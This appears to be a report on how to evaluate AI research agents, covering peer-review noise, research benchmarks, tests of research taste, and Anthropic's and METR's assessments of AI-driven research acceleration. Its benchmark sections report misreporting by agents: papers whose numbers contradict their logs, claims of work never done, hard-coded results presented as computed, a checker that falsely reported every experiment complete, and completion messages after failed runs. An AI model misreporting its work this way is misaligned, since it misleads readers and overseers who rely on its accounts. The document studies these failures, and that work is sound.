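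In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes the paper. They sent three of its papers to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, the successful paper described obstacles to helping neural networks generalise, and the two that failed were about mislabelled data and pest detection.

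The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there is a 97% chance that at least one is accepted. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

The team also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others. But its success rate would probably have been lower, and a certificate would have to state that rate. In two other projects, most ideas failed. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas to get one that worked. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, three of four ideas failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference that requires an AI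 as the main author.

These teams disclosed their failures, but developers are not required to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer can generate many papers cheaply and announce only the acceptances.

This matters because peer review is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23%). Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

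$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35\%.$$

The committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Their average scores correlated at 0.59, which is the reliability of one committee's score. The reliability of the bar exam's written tasks is about 0.7.

Each committee also accepted about 15% of the papers that the other rejected. A developer who submitted ten papers of that quality would have an 80% chance of at least one acceptance, so an acceptance is weak evidence unless the developer reports how many papers were submitted. A higher standard would not help, because the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and agreed on only three.

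AI reviewers could read many more papers than human reviewers, but they make different mistakes. Lu and colleagues built one that was about as accurate as human reviewers on papers from 2025, counting accuracy on accepted and rejected papers equally. However, it wrongly accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, which makes it a poor defence against systems that can produce thousands of weak papers. Human reviewers wrongly accepted 17%, but the human figures come from a different conference, so the comparison is rough.

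### Graders who have studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew a research question better than most conference reviewers do. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, grade the result. The agent could not have memorised the findings and cannot look them up online.

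The team took two research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can measure and control the traits of a language model's "persona" by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, but stays silent when the data change harmlessly. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPUs, full internet access and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could also ask AI reviewers for comments.

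The researchers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 (strong reject). They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The engineering also went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent in charge found the cause and fixed it. This surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

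The logs show that the agents repeatedly had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires, and rejected good ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They responded uncreatively when the AI reviewers objected to the design of the experiments, adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also failed to start again when an approach was not working. The agent on the alarm question discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then, with 110 hours left, settled on arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this step "a huge leap".

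The other two failures were in using resources and following instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewers were still recommending rejection. Both also lost track of rules they had acknowledged earlier and submitted papers over the page limit. That alone would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject the papers unread.

Two rejections are weak evidence about an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds three times in four would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. NeurIPS also rejects about three-quarters of the papers that people submit, and nobody gave a human team the same question and six days for comparison. The reviews and logs are better evidence than the number of rejections because they show what went wrong.

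Agents made one of the same mistakes in a much larger project. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 12 weeks in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. The project's researchers also compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers on the same subject. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of the human papers. But major conferences had selected the human papers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

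The graders in the shadow evaluation knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably did not decide the outcome, since the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the project's leaders acknowledge that they may also be biased, because they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They published the experts' reviews so that others can check their interpretation, and want people who disagree to help run future tests.

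The more serious limitation is that Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* makes this objection to most tests of research agents, and cites a test of scientific work on which Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments that were too small. The team planned a larger follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

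### Conditions that scientists set in advance

Into the Unknown tested newer models. For this benchmark, Lee and colleagues collected 135 follow-up papers from nine agents. The 15 problems came from ten scientists, most with ties to American national laboratories. For each problem, the scientist proposed an unpublished direction that builds on one of their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to do.

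One problem is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems are exploratory like this one, so unlike the problems on the Research Entrance Exam, they have no single number to improve. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. They had no time limit and could use the internet. If an agent stopped before its paper was complete, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds.

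A paper must meet three conditions to succeed. Integrity means it contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, so every number must match the agent's logs. Completeness means the agent delivered everything the scientist required, such as the code and a plan dated before the tests. Sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's standard. On one problem, for example, a new way of modelling metals has to match the old one's accuracy using at most half the training data.

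Each condition is a checklist, and under strict grading a paper that fails one item fails the condition. Lee and colleagues also report results under looser grading, which requires a paper to pass 90% of the items. The table shows how many of the 15 papers met each condition under strict grading, with the looser count in brackets. The last column is the share of all completeness and sufficiency items that the agent passed.

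| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency | Items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 71% |
| Each of the other five | 0 (0) | 0 (0 or 1) | 0 (0) | 44–67% |

Strict grading is hard to pass when the checklist is long. An agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each item on a 20-item list would pass the whole list only 3% of the time, so the zeros do not show that the best papers were bad. It is also unclear how a good human paper would do. Claude Opus 5 drafted the checklists, and the scientists then corrected them with 112 edits. Of the 135 papers, 128 lost marks for inadequate files or records, and many published papers might too.

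Sufficiency is also hard to judge because nobody has pursued these directions before, so nobody knows whether every target is achievable. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the old one on one test but needed too much data and did worse on three other materials. The agent acknowledged this and wrote up its results. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, and it may have been, since there was no time limit. But a careful scientist might also have reported the failure and stopped.

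The integrity results are harder to excuse, because an agent can meet that condition by reporting accurately what it did, however the experiment turns out. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 did not match their own code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones, which would be the clearest sign of fabrication.

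Much of the rest may be carelessness, though it still misleads readers who rely on the resulting paper. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. Because the program checked against the incomplete schedule, it reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run. Such errors seem to be common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of ten models in which three-quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

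Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misreporting in their two papers, although the same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 problems in Into the Unknown. The standards differ, since Kirgis's team looked for attempts to make results seem more compelling, while Lee's checklists also penalise careless mismatches. The scaffold may also matter, since the lead agent in the shadow evaluations was instructed to double-check its subagents' work and caught five false reports before they reached the final draft.

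GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 problems, a result that could appear on a certificate of honesty. The 95% interval for that pass rate is about 48% to 89%. Even at 89%, roughly one paper in ten would contain something untrue or unverifiable.

Lee and colleagues also read the records behind 64 of the papers. In 58 cases the agent had checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 it had noticed a shortfall and carried on without fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behaviour with different questions and graders, so it is probably a weakness of these agents rather than a product of either test.

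### A judge that also took the test

GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times, including the 15 it had written, which did best. An item counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

The judge could inspect the code and logs as well as the paper, which is a strength of the design. In the project Maier describes, AI referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They could not distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones. When a guest editor turned the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the main conclusion.

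To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which agent had written each one. They split the reviews into separate criticisms and looked for each criticism in the automatic grading.

| Subject of the criticism | Number | Covered by the checklist | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
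| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The automatic grading therefore reproduced only about half of the criticisms of quality and impact (0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48). For example, one scientist complained that a paper mentioned earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge had given full marks on this point because the paper compared its method with many others.

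The perfect agreement on goals is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy. The check starts from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that found fault with everything would also agree with them. The check cannot show how often the judge would fail a good paper. It also included no papers by Astra, so it cannot show whether Astra is lenient towards its own work.

In a second check, which measured consistency, Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 87% of 52 papers, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a good reason to prefer Astra as a judge, but it does not rule out bias. Having the scientists grade Astra's papers blind would be a better test of that. Leniency towards itself could have inflated Astra's 11 passes and its lead over the other agents. It cannot explain why none of Astra's papers met every condition, because leniency would have made that result less likely.

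### Proofs that a computer can check

While agents were failing these tests, other AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

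In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on a standard infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nontrivial closed part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal Claude model found a counterexample, so the answer to the problem is no.

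Neither result needs a credential, because computers have checked both proofs. A formal proof is written in a precise language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. A wrong proof would fail this check whoever wrote it, so a reader does not need to know the agent's exam scores or how honest it usually is. A credential helps people decide whether to trust work they cannot check themselves.

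A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. The sequel to OpenAI's result shows why the details matter. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A proof checker can confirm both this theorem and OpenAI's, but it cannot determine which one answers the question someone has in mind.

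Proofs in ordinary prose take much more work to grade than formal proofs, which leave nothing to debate. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes First Proof, in which AI systems try to solve ten research-level problems from working mathematicians. The organisers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading the answers. The best system got "six or seven" right. The count is inexact because the experts found it hard to say whether some flaws were minor.

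Mathematicians had also settled in advance what would count as an answer to the two famous problems. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer their question, and those decisions led to much of what went wrong.

The number of attempts also matters. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents all worked for the full 88 hours, they used about 100 years of agent time. As on RE-Bench, a low success rate can be enough when a program can identify the successes. If one attempt in 1,000 produced a valid proof, 10,000 attempts would yield about ten valid proofs.

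Now suppose the same agents write 10,000 papers on whether batteries wear out faster in the cold, and ten are sound. A reviewer who accepts every sound paper and only 5% of the others would accept about 500 unsound papers along with the ten sound ones, so 98% of the accepted papers would be unsound. Better reviewing would help, but most accepted papers would be sound only if the reviewer accepted fewer than one in 1,000 of the unsound ones.

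The proofs show that AI systems can do mathematics at the highest level, and the failures on Into the Unknown are no evidence against that. But a proof does not show how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve, so a laboratory that gives one agent one project can learn little from the proof about how likely the agent is to succeed.

A proof also does not show where its ideas came from. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies seeing that work. The theorem is true either way, but anyone who wants to know what the agents can do without such a lead would need the records of how they found the proof.

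## Judging which research is worth doing

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not have to choose it, because mathematicians had long agreed that it was important. An agent working alone would have to choose its own project, and a poor choice wastes all the work that follows. Suppose one in five possible projects is worth doing and an agent carries out 90% of its projects correctly. If it chooses at random, 18% of its projects produce something useful. Carrying out every project correctly would raise that only to 20%, but picking a worthwhile project half the time would raise it to 45%.

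Poor choices of this kind hurt the agents in the shadow evaluations more than their engineering did. AI companies also seem cautious about leaving such choices to agents. *rTaste* cites an early 2026 risk assessment in which METR found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can recognise a good research proposal. "Taste" is researchers' informal word for research judgement. The model reads two proposals for AI safety experiments and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred.

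Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 proposals by human researchers and had it infer questions that might have prompted them. One question was what research would help when a model's defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. Opus drafted about 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question, or 135 in all.

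Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Neither pair heard the other's discussion, so each pair's scores could be used to check the other's.

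Given two proposals for the same question, researchers from different pairs at first preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Overall agreement was no better after discussion, at 49%. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, they agreed with the other pair 68% of the time.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only strong-confidence judgements in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They compared proposals across questions as well as within them, which gave many more pairs. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

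To estimate how well a person would do, the team compared these labels with scores from the other pair of researchers and found 77% agreement. Often no single researcher in that pair had scored both proposals, so the team drew one person's score for each. In the 50 cases where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These figures may be slightly high because the team tested its filters on the same ratings.

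### What 60% on 92 pairs can show

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} \approx 0.051,$$

which gives a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so this result is right at the edge of what chance can explain. Fable was also the best of many. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be roughly a 45% chance of at least one reaching 60%.

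Other results suggest that Fable was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. Baig and colleagues also report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The interval for that score, about 58% to 80%, is above chance and includes the human estimate.

If both figures come from the same runs, Fable must have scored only about 23% on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question best, although the team had instructed the raters not to focus on that. When the team hid the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A bias like this is probably easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

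The 17-point gap between Fable and the researchers is also uncertain. The team could check the human estimate on only 85 pairs, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 30 points, assuming the pairs are independent. But some pairs share proposals, and if that reduces the information to that of 50 independent pairs, the interval runs from just below zero to about 35. No model has therefore yet been shown to match these researchers' judgement, but the results don't establish that every model falls short of it.

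Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues report that both scored near chance on this test. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would rarely produce a score below about 40%, so even that model may only have been guessing.

The team's filtering process may also have made the test unusually hard for Claude models. Opus 4.6 graded the drafts during filtering, and about 3 of every 80 drafts survived. If Claude models detect some kinds of weakness but not others, the surviving proposals will differ mostly in ways that Claude models miss. This is another case of range restriction, and it would push related models' scores towards chance even if they could easily sort the original drafts.

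In the comments on *TASTE* at LessWrong, an online forum, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not. The team conceded that a fairer conclusion might compare models with "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, much less than most people would want before committing months of work.

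### Experts can agree and be wrong

The main objection to TASTE is that a model may be right when it disagrees with experts. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle these disagreements. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no single experiment can settle. Many of the other causes were more mundane, such as somebody misreading the proposal, which happened in 17% of cases.

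Some direct evidence shows that expert opinion of research ideas can differ from the results. *rTaste* describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, experts who did not know the source of the ideas rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the second, researchers carried out ideas from both groups, and the models' advantage disappeared. A benchmark based on the original ratings would have given a judge a higher score for preferring ideas that turned out to be no better.

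Citations are another possible standard, since they accumulate after the work is done. One benchmark from 2025 ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they gained citations, and had models choose between short descriptions of the papers' main ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Nobody tested human researchers on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the ranking anyone could have predicted. Citations also depend on how famous the laboratory is and which topics are in fashion.

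*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison tests whether a model can anticipate its field, so a proposal better than anything the field tried would score badly.

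### Forecasts of experimental results

Researchers with good judgement should have some idea of what an experiment will show, and their forecasts can be scored against the result without asking anyone's opinion. *rTaste* lists several recent studies that ask models for such forecasts, for example which of two published ideas will do better on a benchmark or which training recipe will work best.

*rTaste* (October 2026) asked agents to predict the results of experiments they had designed. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. For each experiment, the agent set a passing threshold for the result and estimated the probability of meeting it. It also ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the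 lowest-ranked, and three AI models judged the results.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts. If $p_i$ is the stated probability for experiment $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it did not, the score over $n$ experiments is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The agents averaged 0.192, while a forecast that used only the pass rate on the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the outcomes.

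They did not seem to learn it from their preparation. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as accurately as the agent that had also searched the literature and read the code. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a better score, 0.179.

Scores from different agents are hard to compare because each agent chose its own experiments. The last column of the table gives the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall pass rate for that agent's experiments.

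| Model | Experiments that passed | Agent's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best score partly because it set strict thresholds that its experiments usually missed. It improved on the constant forecast by 25%, compared with 10% for Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Luna did worse than the constant forecast. An agent could also get an excellent score while discovering almost nothing, by proposing experiments with obvious outcomes. If it were 95% sure of each prediction and right 95% of the time, it would score about 0.05.

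Accurate forecasting is therefore only part of research judgement, and the agents were less convincing at choosing experiments. They ranked first the experiment that the AI judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

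The judges still considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. All of these labels come from AI models, two of which were also among the six tested, and there is no human baseline. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them.

### Choosing experiments for a given problem

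Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and results come back quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote and ran the code every time. This separates judgement from programming skill better than most scored research tasks do.

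Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each problem and divided the computing time it used by the time a model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would reach an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours.

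The comparison was demanding because it set the average of a model's six runs against the best of about three people. But Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. After every experiment, the model received a score showing whether its last idea had worked. The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE had no such score, and neither does someone choosing what to research for the next year.

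In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A certificate could reasonably cover the design of experiments for a stated problem, at least in machine learning, but that result should not be treated as evidence that an agent can choose problems well.

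### A test of research taste for people

Tests of research judgement are not well established for people either. MATS, an AI safety fellowship that also supplied some of TASTE's raters, asked applicants for its summer 2026 programme to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 applicants' scores on this exercise with those rankings.

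The analysis uses the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a score predicts whether a mentor will rank an applicant. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, so a test with no predictive value has an AUC of 0.5. The taste test had an AUC of 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694), almost the same as the 0.624 for a composite score based on research experience, technical skill and soft skills. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier.

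The test may add more to the composite than MATS suggests. MATS concludes that it does not add dramatically, but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so they seem to measure different things. If both scores are normally distributed and independent, their best combination would have an AUC of about 0.68.

These figures are weaker evidence about research judgement than they first appear. Mentors seem to have seen the test results, since MATS says they disregarded high scores when there was evidence of cheating. If so, the scores may have influenced the rankings they are supposed to predict. A mentor's ranking is also another expert opinion, formed before the applicant had done any research in the programme. Recommendation letters, by contrast, were at least somewhat related to the papers that biomedical students later published.

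The 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on this test of research taste, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Some of the flagged applicants may have been strong candidates anyway. But if help from a chatbot was enough to earn those marks, an AI system could pass the test while still choosing poor projects.

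## Performance in supervised work

An applicant can use a chatbot to help with a written test, but months of work beside an experienced colleague are harder to fake. Professions usually combine exams with supervised practice, in which a candidate does the job while a qualified person corrects mistakes and takes responsibility for the result.

### Supervised practice in medicine and law

Medicine requires the most supervised work. An American doctor training in internal medicine spends three years in residency and gains independence gradually. Most American lawyers can practise alone as soon as they are licensed, but a few states have begun to rely more on supervised work.

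Since 2024, law graduates in Oregon have been able to skip the bar exam by doing 675 hours of supervised legal work and submitting a portfolio for the state's bar examiners to grade. Nevada is keeping exams but changing them. UC Law SF, a San Francisco law school whose dean served on the task force behind the plan, says the new requirements take effect in February 2027. Candidates will take a multiple-choice test of basic law, usually while still at law school, and a performance test soon after graduating. They must also complete 60 hours of supervised practice.

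It is too early to say whether either route produces better lawyers. Nevada's route has not begun, and disciplinary records will be of little use in judging Oregon's for years, because lawyers are rarely disciplined early in their careers. UC Law SF compares Nevada's practice requirement to medical residency, but the requirement is only 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

Assessments based on watching someone work can also be inaccurate. In the study by Gray and colleagues, exam scores predicted patients' deaths, but residency ratings did not. Oregon partly avoids this problem by having outside examiners grade the portfolio, but the portfolio may reflect the supervisor's corrections as well as the candidate's work.

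Suppose a trainee makes a serious mistake in 20% of cases and the supervisor corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes. Then 2% of the finished work contains a serious mistake, and anyone who sees only the finished work will badly underestimate how often the trainee goes wrong. To know how the trainee would do alone, someone has to record the corrections. The same is true of AI agents when people check and repair their work before using it.

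### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 decision

AI developers have their own reason to ask whether a model can do research, since a model that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that people could not make it safe in time. Anthropic has therefore set capability thresholds that require further precautions. In February 2026 it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

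Automated tests could no longer settle this. According to the AI education company SmarterX, Opus 4.6 scored 427 on one code-optimisation test, where 300 was supposed to represent 40 hours of human work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the model had saturated most of these tests, meaning it scored too high for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

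The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely", even though a 40% chance is too high to rule the outcome out.

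Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. Because Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers, it could correct misunderstandings that made the model look too capable but not those that made it look too weak.

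The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title named the safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and earlier evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their work. According to SmarterX, the same 16 people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. Without the one 700% answer, the average would have been about 115%.

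METR also questioned whether a firm "no" would have been enough. AI could speed up progress enormously without completely replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. This seems reasonable, but it means the best evidence came from outside the survey. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although Anthropic made no redactions.

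### From replacing researchers to speeding them up

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic now assesses whether a model is close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and whether the model has crossed the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research due to AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic concluded that neither was true. For Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic cited outside testing by METR as consistent with its own assessment.

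METR has also tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing employee surveys and data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

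Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about the thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not triggered its threshold for research acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), pointing out that METR had published its estimate only days earlier.

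The estimate has a more basic limitation as evidence for a credential, because it describes a company whose staff choose the projects and correct the agents. The company's research could go twice as fast even if no agent could run a project alone.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps without relying on people's impressions. METR's 2025 trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each of the tasks that experienced open-source developers had listed from their own projects. According to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and experts forecast a cut of 38% to 39%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

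The tools in that trial are long out of date, so its result is weak evidence about current agents. It is still a good reason to doubt surveys in which staff estimate their own gains.

METR (2026) had trouble getting a fair sample for a second trial with newer tools. Some developers now expected so much from AI that they stayed out or held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

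This selection can hide much of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on 30 others of the same length, an average saving of 25%. If developers keep 20 of those 30 out of the trial, it will show a saving of only about 16%. For this reason, METR treats its newer estimate as a probable lower bound.

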